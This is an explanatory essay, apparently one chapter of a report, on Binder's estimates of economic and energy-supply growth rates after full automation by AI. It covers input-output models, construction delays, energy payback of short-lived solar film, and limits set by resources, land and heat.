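Here *x* lists how much each industry produces in a year. *A* gives the materials and energy used up per unit of output, and *K* gives the equipment and buildings an industry needs per unit of yearly output. A share *d* of that capital wears out every year, and *g* is the growth rate. The right-hand side adds up what production uses (*Ax*), replacements for worn-out capital (*dKx*) and new capital for growth (*gKx*). It includes no consumption by people. The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries meets the condition.

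Take an economy with two industries, machines and energy. To make one machine a year takes one machine and 0.2 units of energy. To make one unit of energy a year takes two machines. Each year 5% of the machines wear out. If the economy makes 100 machines a year:

- Energy needed: 100 × 0.2 = 20 units
- Machines in use: 100 to make machines + 40 to make energy = 140
- Replacements: 5% of 140 = 7
- Left for growth: 100 − 7 = 93
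- *g* = 93 ÷ 140 = 0.66

The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.66, or just over a year. Because *g* is a continuous rate, the stock grows by 94% over a full year, not 66%.

If each unit of energy took four machines to produce instead of two, the economy would need 180 machines to make the same 100. Nine would wear out, so *g* would fall by about a quarter, to 91 ÷ 180, or 0.51. The doubling time would then be about 1.4 years.

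The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries. Suppose it starts with 70 machines in each industry. It has far more energy than it can use, but it can make only 70 machines a year, so its stock grows at 0.45 instead of 0.66. If it put every new machine into machine-making, it would reach the right mix in about 11 months. A real economy would take much longer, since it starts with offices and shopping centres that can't make anything.

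### What American data give

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel America would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies von Neumann's method to such tables in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses American data for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and official figures on their equipment, how fast it wears out and how intensively plants run. He assumes that AI can do all human work but that technology doesn't otherwise improve.

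Replacing workers costs something too. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body can replace about four full-time workers, because it works around the clock. Its thinking happens in a data centre, where a server and its share of the building cost $425,000 and can do the thinking of about 130 workers:

- $30,000 ÷ 4 = $7,500 of robot per manual worker
- $425,000 ÷ 130 = about $3,300 of computing per worker

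So replacing a manual worker who costs $70,000 a year takes about $11,000 of equipment. The table shows Binder's growth rates as he adds this and other costs one at a time. "Emergency" means round-the-clock shifts, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. "Non-stop" is a theoretical maximum with no downtime.

| Growth rate per year | Plants run as now | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
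| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With robots and computing included, the economy would double in 1.2 years at today's rate of use and in about ten and a half months at the emergency rate. Binder expects automated plants to run between the emergency and non-stop rates, because robots could maintain them faster than people.

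Binder also tested what happens if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Growth falls to 0.33 a year at today's rate of use and 0.46 at the emergency rate. At today's rate, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not slow growth significantly. The test doesn't cover the full uncertainty about how much computing would match a human brain. At the high end of Carlsmith's range, computing alone would cost about $330,000 per worker, although better software would probably reduce that within a few years.

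For the last row, Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a society should save:

- Growth = (maximum growth − discount rate) ÷ *η*
- (0.95 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5 = 0.57

The number *η* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average answer was 1.35. Binder's figures fit an *η* of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. That discount rate is high, but a society might well be impatient if it thought war or another disaster could destroy what it had built.

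In an economy that grew this fast, construction and machinery would make up 37% of output, up from about 6% today, while robots would make up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries, and most of the results were close to the US figure.

Leontief's steel forecast is some evidence that the method is reliable, but it covered five years in an economy that changed fairly little. In Binder's calculation, machinery's share of output rises 16-fold, and nobody knows whether the 2017 recipes would still work after such a change. Some industries might also need scarce skills, sites or materials that the tables don't record.

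### Cheaper machines and older methods

The first results keep every industry's production methods as they were in 2017. Later in the series, Binder lets the methods change, but only to techniques that companies already use or once used. He looks at four changes, starting from 0.68 a year at the emergency rate with quick construction.

He is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Removing them raises growth to 0.88.

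Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would also help. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the share that wears out each year. Compare a $100 machine that lasts 30 years with a $60 machine that lasts ten:

| Interest rate | $100 machine, 30 years | $60 machine, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.30 a year | $9.00 a year |
| 70% | $73 a year | $48 a year |

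At today's interest rates, the durable machine is the better buy. But in an economy that grows at 0.7 a year, the cheap machine is a much better buy, because money tied up in a durable one could have built other machines. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billion-fold over the durable machine's 30-year life, and the machine would be a negligible part of the total for most of that time.

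Binder finds that cheaper, shorter-lived capital could by itself raise growth from 0.68 to almost 0.85. This is one of his weaker results because he had Claude, an AI model, estimate how far engineers could cut down each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

The other two changes are better management and a switch to production methods that use more labour and fewer machines. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, so companies would no longer need expensive machinery to save labour. All four changes together give 1.28–1.41 a year.

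Older American methods could allow even faster growth. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less equipment per tonne, which is an advantage when labour is nearly free. Binder finds that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. When he lets 97 industries choose the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and makes most of the other changes, growth reaches 1.69–1.84.

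His overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The first set of results is a safer guide, because many of the later gains depend on rough guesses about equipment nobody has designed, and because long construction times matter more the faster the economy grows.

### Why many economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, published a widely cited estimate of AI's effect that year. He reckoned that within ten years AI could profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%:

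- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Productivity would therefore be about 0.7% higher after ten years, and GDP about 1% higher. The multiplication is a sound way to add up small improvements, and it shows why an impressive technology can have a modest effect if it affects few tasks. But the estimate treats AI's abilities in 2023 as more or less fixed, as Binder objects, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that could do everything.

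In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy gives a broader, historical reason for doubt. Electricity, engines and computers all transformed the American economy, yet growth stayed close to 2% a year. He accepts that some Asian countries grew much faster for a while, but nobody thinks a sudden supply of intelligence caused it. However, none of those technologies could replace workers altogether, so their record is weak evidence about how full automation would affect growth.

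The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* adds that rich countries already struggle to sustain 3% growth, and that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times today's GDP with current methods. An economy that doubled every year would grow 30-fold in about five years.

The most serious objection comes from models with bottlenecks, such as the one Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2017. In these models, growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Farming is the usual example. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and less than 2% do now, because machines and fertiliser made each farm worker far more productive. Food became so cheap that further progress in farming hardly affects GDP. If AI did the same to manufacturing, most spending would shift to whatever still needed people.

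Suppose production requires ten tasks, each done by ten workers, and the slowest task is a bottleneck that limits total output. If machines take over nine of the tasks and the same ten people keep doing the last one, output doesn't rise. If the other 90 workers join them, output rises tenfold, but it can rise further only if people get better at that task or machines learn it.

Binder uses this second case in his reply. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects someone to automate the last tasks by then. That growth would take a little over four doublings. If electricity grew in proportion, America alone would generate about 11 TW, three times what the world generates today. Even if those tasks were never automated, the shortage of workers would halt growth only after AI was directing far more industry than any country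 has now.

The reply assumes that the other workers can learn the last task quickly. That might not be true if the last tasks include repairing lithography machines, which takes years to learn. Lee's scattered jobs in mines and under floors would be easier to teach, but someone would still have to move people to them. For a few years, bottlenecks like these could keep growth well below Binder's rates, even with millions of people out of work.

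Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a more favourable conclusion in a chapter for the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He distinguishes work that is essential to growth from work that isn't. If AI can do both kinds and computing power keeps expanding, the economy eventually automates all the essential work. Output then grows along with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may still do some of the other work, such as therapy or singing, without holding back steel production.

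Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Binder forecasts physical output, whereas bottleneck models are usually about GDP. GDP can grow slowly even when factories produce far more, as in the toy economy of machines and haircuts, so Binder and a cautious economist could both be right about the same year.

### Chips

Every robot and automated office would need chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the ways AI could help improve or expand AI, and judges that chip production probably has the longest delay. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year. But part of that growth comes from AI companies taking factory capacity and memory from other customers, which can't continue for long.

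Binder's model shows no sign of a chip shortage, since data centres make up only 0.5% of output. An economy could spend several times as much on chip factories at little cost relative to its total output. But money isn't the main constraint, and the model is poorly suited to finding other constraints. Its equipment data cover only about 70 groups of industries, so it assigns a chip factory the average for all computer and electronics makers, although a chip factory needs far more equipment per dollar of sales than most of them. The model also can't represent the fact that a single company makes all the EUV machines.

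Better software and older types of chip could make up for slow chip production for a while, much as they could for an AI population that had to sustain itself. But chips are the physical bottleneck most likely to delay the first few doublings, because no one has tried to expand the whole supply chain nearly that fast.

### Construction time

A factory ties up steel and machinery for months or years before it produces anything. Suppose that everything an economy builds starts work after a delay of *L* years. If it would grow at a rate *r* without the delay, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies:

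- *g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

With an *r* of 0.79, a delay of one year lowers *g* to 0.49 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to 17. The delay slows growth more as the economy gets more productive. If *r* doubled to 1.58, *g* would rise by only about half, to 0.75.

Binder calculates the effect with separate delays for buildings and equipment:

| Average delay for buildings | Growth, no delay for equipment | Growth, 6-month delay for equipment |
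|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders don't use all the materials on the first day. A two-year delay therefore means a typical building takes four years. Most factories take one or two years, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Even in the slowest case in the table, the economy would double in a year and a half.

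Buyers wait a long time for transformers and gas turbines today mostly because their orders sit in a queue. Binder estimates that making a large transformer takes only about three months. The queues would disappear only if manufacturers expanded much more eagerly than they do now, but an economy with unlimited robots and huge demand would give them good reason to.

Construction time is therefore not a convincing reason to expect growth of only a few percent. But it could slow growth considerably in the first few years, when people would still do much of the building and most of the equipment would be the wrong kind. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double for the first time, even though the automated part would grow quickly from almost nothing.

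### Who would buy it all

Companies normally build factories because they expect to sell the products, and people can use only so many cars. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is between three and four doublings, so demand for ordinary goods could support roughly four years of growth at his central rate of 0.56. That growth would last longer if people also wanted things they can't afford now, such as custom-built mansions.

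If automation took away people's wages, they would need shares in the machines or payments from the government to buy those goods. In the short run, however, Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and builders, prices of physical goods to rise, and factories perhaps to hire more people.

Some economists would expect a flood of AI labour to drive down its price, and others would expect the economy to find new uses for it. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* argues that both would happen very quickly. A high price makes it profitable to produce more AI workers, while a low price makes it profitable for entrepreneurs, including AI ones, to find more work for them.

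Growth would also depend on demand. After a few years of annual doubling, most output would have to serve something other than household consumption. Governments could use it for weapons, since an arms race has no natural stopping point, and AI companies could use it for computing. If nobody wanted anything on that scale, owners would stop reinvesting and growth would slow, however quickly the machines could copy themselves.

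### Who would allow it

Governments could slow an industrial explosion through permits, taxes or bans. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast from July 2026, Binder argues that output could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. He also expects restraint to break down, because a state or country that restricted growth would soon fall far behind one that allowed it. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the other would produce about twice as much.

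The effect on growth depends on the type of rule. If officials take two years to approve a factory before work begins, the builder can apply early and has little capital tied up while waiting. A limit on the number of factories, or a pause like the one in Texas, would reduce growth directly.

Binder's argument about competition applies more strongly to rules in a single state than to an agreement among the countries that dominate the supply chain. An automated economy first needs advanced chips and machine tools from a handful of countries. Those countries could hold it back for years if they worked together, but that would be hard if they distrusted one another. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this kind of race.

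### From possible to likely

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of the same podcast, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the title of Binder's essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, because his calculations assume full automation and don't show whether it will happen.

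Binder partly accepts this. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. He thinks they may be right about that, but he considers it a claim about technology rather than economics.

But full automation would not guarantee annual doubling. In the two-industry example, the economy doubled in about a year because nobody consumed anything. If its people consumed four-fifths of the output, as Americans do today, *g* would be 0.2 ÷ 1.4 − 0.05, or 0.09 a year, and the doubling time would be seven and a half years. How much people reinvest depends on competition, politics and who owns the machines.

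Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a 2023 review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as about ten times the rate of today's richest economies, or 20–30% a year. It considers such growth plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but concludes that nobody should be highly confident of it. The slowest case in Binder's first table works out at about 26% a year, which would meet that standard for physical output. In the example where people keep four-fifths of the output, growth is just under 10% a year, which is well short of explosive but still several times faster than American economic growth in recent decades.

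## How energy supply would grow after full automation

No country has the mix of industries it would need to grow at the Von Neumann rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that an economy growing at that rate would have 17% of its output in machinery and 7% in basic metals, compared with about 1% and 0.6% in the United States today. Even if AI and robots could do every job tomorrow, they would have to spend the first few years building machine shops and smelters, and electricity supply would grow more slowly than almost anything else they needed.

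### Starting small

Binder begins with a rough calculation. Suppose investors put a share *f* of GDP every year into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests all its output and grows at a rate *g*. Total output has doubled once the automated part produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital:

- Years to double = ln(1 + *gk*/*f*) ÷ *g*

If *g* is 0.6 a year and *k* is 3, output would double in 4.5 years if the United States put everything it now invests in buildings and equipment, about 13% of GDP, into the automated economy. If it put in only 0.1% of GDP, output would double in 12.5 years. Binder gets about five and twelve years. Cutting investment 130-fold less than triples the time to double because most of the growth comes from compounding.

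A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $31 billion a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a 1 GW data centre, so a single large company could in principle pay for the slow version. In practice it would struggle, because the formula assumes that even a tiny automated economy can contain a little of every industry, and some industries can't be built at such a small scale. A single modern chip factory, for example, can cost $20 billion.

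### The timetable

Binder's main model follows 71 American industries. A planner decides at every moment which industries to expand. Each industry can produce only up to its capacity, and its output must supply other industries, replace worn-out equipment and meet people's current consumption before any can go toward growth. Binder keeps consumption and net trade at today's levels throughout the transition.

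The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. Someone who wants as many shoes or as much electricity as possible in 20 years should start by building machine tools and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip can save time by going out of the way to reach a turnpike, or motorway.

The table shows how many years utilities take after full automation to reach two, four and eight times their present output. In American accounts, utilities cover the supply of electricity, gas and water. Binder uses their output as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy because everything takes energy to make.

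| Utilities' output | Free labour | With the cost of robots and computing | Same, with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Even in the fastest case, energy supply doesn't double within two years. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small, but power companies are already a large part of the economy, so the planner has fewer spare resources to redirect towards them. A power station also needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of yearly sales.

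The later doublings are much quicker. By the time utilities have doubled, the economy has most of the machine-making industry it needs, so the third doubling takes 1.1 to 1.5 years.

Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling by almost two years. Some of that saving probably comes from existing plants. In the model's data, American utilities produce 73% of the output they could sustain, so they could produce over a third more without new construction, though not from solar and wind farms.

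The supply of robots doesn't limit growth in the model. With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early numbers are roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's parts-based estimate that 5–15 million robots a year could be made in 2030 after a sudden jump in demand.

Binder finds that reusing America's existing buildings and equipment, for example by tearing down offices and shopping centres for parts, would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people still use most of it, and much of the rest is housing, which can't be used to make machines.

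### Delays and reinvestment

These times assume that new plants work as soon as someone pays for them, and that all output beyond today's consumption is reinvested. Binder relaxes both assumptions. In the next table, plants run around the clock, and people reinvest either 50% or 30% of GDP. The delay between paying for a plant and running it is again an average, about half the construction time.

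| | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling, 50% reinvested | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Second doubling complete | 4.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.4 years |
| First doubling, 30% reinvested | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Second doubling complete | 6.6 years | 8.5 years | over 10 years |

With half of GDP reinvested and a half-year delay, energy supply doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Binder summarizes this as electricity doubling in about four years and then again in another two.

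Reinvesting half of GDP is plausible, since China invested about 47% of its GDP in 2011. Raising the share above roughly 70% makes no difference, because the machine-making industries can't expand any faster. Even if people consumed 80% of GDP, energy supply would double in under six years if there were no delays.

Delays have a larger effect. At 50% reinvestment, a one-year delay adds 3.2 years to the first doubling, and Binder finds that the relationship is roughly linear. If it remained so, the first doubling would take about nine years with a two-year delay. That delay corresponds to a typical project taking four years to build, which is normal for a transmission line and fast for a reactor.

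### How this compares with the past

The first doubling, in 4.3 years, means average growth of 17.5% a year. That is only a little faster than the growth in China's electricity generation from 2002 to 2007, which was 15% a year with human workers. The slowest case in the table, a doubling in 6.7 years, means growth of 11% a year, slightly less than China managed from 2000 to 2010. The nine-year doubling means growth of 8% a year, about the same as in the United States after the Second World War.

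The amounts of electricity would be more unusual. The United States generates 545 GW on average, so doubling that in 4.3 years would mean adding about 127 GW a year. The plants that China opened in 2025 can supply about 117 GW, and the plants that American developers planned for 2026 could supply about 17 GW. The United States would have to build more than seven times as fast as it does now, and slightly faster than China did in 2025. For the second doubling, it would have to add more than 470 GW a year, four times what China added in 2025, and no country has come close to that.

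The first doubling is therefore believable if the machines exist, while the second depends much more on the model being right. But the first alone would be enough for resource use on the scale of a national economy. Since consumption barely grows in the early years, most of the extra 545 GW would go to automated industry, which would then use about as much electricity as the United States does today. AI would direct that industry, but whether AI also controlled it would depend on whether people could still stop the AI.

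### What the model leaves out

The timeline starts when machines can already do every job in every industry at a low price. A real transition would start with prototypes, and the first automated building crews would probably be slow. But some of the work would happen earlier. If companies build power stations, robot factories and chip plants in the years before full automation, the economy will need less rearranging when it arrives.

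Permits and politics are missing too. When Binder refined his construction times later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removed all regulatory time and ignored order backlogs. These omissions are reasonable for an economy that has been growing quickly for a decade, but they matter a great deal in the first four years, because GE Vernova's turbine backlog alone is about six years long.

The planner also coordinates construction far better than any real economy does. It knows years ahead how many transformers it will need, and it never builds a power station where the grid has no spare capacity. Private firms would make expensive mistakes, as American gas-plant developers did around 2002.

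China might go through the transition faster than the United States. It makes more than half of the world's steel and most of its solar panels, so it already has more of the heavy industry that the modelled economy builds in its first years. Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese data, but told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labour and less capital.

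### Energy payback time

In the long run, energy supply can't grow faster than power plants can produce the energy needed to build more of them. Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose the owner of 100 such panels uses all their electricity to make more panels. They produce 1,000 megajoules a day, enough for ten new panels, so the field grows by about 10% a day. In general:

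- Maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time
- Minimum doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

The field would double in about a week if all its electricity went into expanding it. Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, which limits them to one doubling about every eight months.

Binder uses the input-output tables to calculate the same kind of payback for other industries. A steel mill, for example, has to produce enough steel to replace itself, including the steel in the machines that its suppliers use. He compares today's energy supply with an economy in which electricity replaces all fossil fuels and comes from solar farms:

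| | Payback with today's energy supply | Payback with solar electricity only |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Whole economy's maximum growth rate | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Energy supply takes the longest to expand in both cases. The payback time for electric power rises so much in the solar economy partly because electricity has to supply all the energy. Today, much of the energy used to build a power plant comes from fuel burned directly in blast furnaces and cement kilns, which the tables count under oil, gas and coal. A solar farm also needs more equipment than a gas plant for the same output.

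The 1.15 is not comparable with the growth rates at the start of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It assumes plants that run around the clock and have nothing in them that exists only for human workers. It also seems to leave out construction time, since Binder got 0.88 from the same assumptions with quick construction. His earlier figures use less generous assumptions and are a better guide to the cost of giving up fossil fuels:

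| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, at today's costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Solar would grow more slowly still if it had to include enough batteries to last the night. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

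### Solar panels that last a year

Using less material is a more promising way to shorten the energy payback time than improving smelters. Smelters can't become much more efficient, because chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum. A normal solar panel has a sheet of glass and an aluminium frame so that it can survive outdoors for 25 years. That durability would waste material in an economy that doubled every few months.

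Binder therefore designs a solar power system to last one year, with help from the AI model Claude. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheets that farmers lay over soil, and machines unroll it and staple it to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs enough light even when it is only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel, and takes 4.08 megajoules per square metre to make.

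Its payback is easy to check. In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of this into electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring:

- 200 W × 25% × 0.8 = 40 W per square metre
- 4,080,000 joules ÷ 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

Cables, converters, batteries and transmission lines take far more energy than the film itself. The total depends mostly on how far the electricity has to travel:

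| Distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| On site | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Over long distances, batteries save more energy than it takes to make them, because they let the line carry a steady current day and night. Without them, the line would need more metal to carry the midday peak and would sit idle at night. With batteries, the wires and pylons of a 1,000 km line account for well over half of the energy needed to build the system.

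A payback of ten days would allow a doubling in about a week, if the factories that make the film, cables and batteries took no energy to build. Binder estimates how long each kind of factory must run before the energy in its products equals the energy in the factory. For an aluminium smelting cell:

- Energy to build the cell: 2.6 terajoules
- Energy in the aluminium it makes in a year: 62 terajoules
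- 2.6 ÷ 62 × 365 = about 15 days

When growth is fast, most factories are young and have had little time to earn back this energy. Their cost therefore rises with the growth rate *g*. For the 1,000 km system with storage, with time in days, Binder's result is:

- 1/*g* = 10.4 + 154*g*

This gives a *g* of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days once he includes the time needed to smelt the metal, assemble the factories and heat the furnaces. Shipping adds more, but across all his designs the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit between steps. With factories no better than today's, the doubling time would be 32 days before counting these delays.

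### Could it work?

Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it don't exist yet at any useful scale. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached about 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but keeping perovskite dry and stable outdoors for a year under thin plastic is much harder. The batteries, which turn iron ore into iron and back, depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year.

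According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, past energy technologies took over 30 years on average to get from invention to the first commercial product, and another 20 to reach the mass market. Perovskite solar cells have moved faster. They date from 2009, and a British company shipped its first commercial panels in 2024, but those panels still use ordinary silicon beneath the perovskite and glass above it. AIs might do the remaining development much faster than people would, but they would still have to leave samples in the sun to see how long they last.

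Even a short-lived film would leave most of the system's output for other uses. Replacing the whole system every year would take about 3% of its output (10.4 days out of 365). Replacing it every three months would take 12%, and replacing it every month would take more than a third.

Even if the design works, the economy as a whole wouldn't double every two weeks. Binder finds that completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Trucks, robots and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film, and he has no comparable estimate of how fast advanced technology could make them. His solar design shows that energy need not limit growth forever, but it isn't evidence about the first decade after full automation, when the economy would probably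 depend on ordinary panels, gas turbines and reactors.

### Oil, carbon and minerals

Exponential growth reaches physical limits sooner than people tend to expect. The world uses about 18–19 TW of primary energy on average, so one doubling would raise that to about 36 TW, four to almost 300 TW and eight to about 4,600 TW. Counting doublings shows roughly how long each resource would last.

Oil would run short first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with present methods, oil would limit the economy to about two doublings, because making enough machines and buildings for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. But companies in a few places already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and electric motors can replace many engines, so an oil shortage would change how the economy grew more than it would stop the growth.

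There is enough coal and gas for much longer growth, but not enough room in the atmosphere for the carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, calculated how much more the world could emit with a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C of warming. Roughly 850 billion tonnes of that are left. Fossil fuels and cement emit about 38 billion tonnes a year. If emissions grew in step with energy use on Binder's timetable of 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years per doubling:

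- First doubling: 38 × 4.3 ÷ 0.69 = 237 billion tonnes
- Second: 76 × 1.9 ÷ 0.69 = 209 billion tonnes
- Third: 152 × 1.5 ÷ 0.69 = 330 billion tonnes

That adds up to about 780 billion tonnes in under eight years, and the rest would be used up a few months into the fourth doubling. Unlike an oil shortage, this limit applies only if whoever runs the economy chooses to respect it.

The one-year solar system would use up all known reserves of caesium and iodine, which are both used in its perovskite, at about 60–70 TW, less than two doublings from today. Production would become a problem even earlier, because supplying 18 TW would take 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, around 50 years of output at the current rate. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, but extracting it would cost more. Binder thinks other perovskite recipes could avoid caesium. Tin reserves would last until almost 500 TW.

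Copper is a more general problem, because the rest of the economy needs it too. Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines means mining about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much poorer the ore would get:

| Size of economy | Copper in the ore that miners would have to use |
|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% |
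| 2 times | 0.37% |
| 5 times | 0.25% |
| 10 times | about 0.15% |

At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. So with today's methods, copper would become a serious constraint after a little more than three doublings. Aluminium could replace most of the copper. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium wire that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much.

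### Land and heat

At 40 watts per square metre, supplying 18 TW would take about 450,000 square kilometres of film, slightly more than the area of California, with more needed to charge the batteries. Covering the whole Sahara would give roughly 370 TW, or 4.4 doublings from today's energy use. Covering all the land on Earth would give 6,000 TW, or 8.4 doublings, but would leave no land for growing food. Much of that land is less sunny than Binder assumes, so the true figure is lower.

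A solar industry that doubled every 16 days would grow from 18 TW to that limit in about four and a half months. No technology could therefore keep doubling energy supply on Earth every few weeks for long.

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up slightly to radiate more. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so each degree corresponds to roughly 1.3 watts per square metre:

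- 1.3 W × 510 trillion square metres of Earth's surface = about 660 TW

Today's energy supply of 18 TW directly warms the planet by less than 0.03°C, which is trivial next to the warming from greenhouse gases. A little more than five doublings of supply would raise this direct warming to 1°C, and one more doubling would raise it to 2°C.

Nuclear and fossil plants release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A nuclear plant produces about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so 220 TW of nuclear electricity would be enough to warm the planet by 1°C. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The difference depends on what they cover:

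| Per square metre | Heat absorbed without the panel | Heat absorbed with it | Extra heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sand that reflects 35% of sunlight | 130 W | 180 W | 50 W |
| Dark ground that reflects 15% | 170 W | 180 W | 10 W |

These figures assume 200 watts of sunlight and a panel that reflects 10% of it. The 180 watts of heat include the 40 watts of electricity, which turn into heat wherever people use them. Getting the same 40 watts from a nuclear plant would add 120 watts of heat. Solar power adds a twelfth as much on dark ground and more than a third as much in a bright desert, though clouds and the air reduce the difference somewhat. Painting roofs or ground elsewhere white could offset part of the extra heat.

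### Energy from space

Collecting energy in space would avoid the shortage of land. It would avoid the heat limit only if the factories and computers moved there too, because power beamed to Earth would turn into heat here, just as nuclear power does. Data centres would be among the easiest facilities to move, since they send back information instead of goods.

The Earth intercepts about 174,000 TW of sunlight, 13 doublings above today's energy use. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much, which would allow another 31 doublings. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how fast a civilisation could spread between galaxies, describes how machines could start capturing most of this output. They would mine the planet Mercury, turn the material into solar collectors around the Sun, and use the power to mine faster. The paper calculates that the machines could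 take Mercury apart in about 31 years, even with a five-year delay between digging up material and getting power from it.

The estimate assumes that self-copying mining machines already work on Mercury, where no spacecraft has ever landed intact. It is a calculation of what physics would allow, and is of very little use for predicting when anyone could begin.

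## When forecasters expect AI to reach this scale

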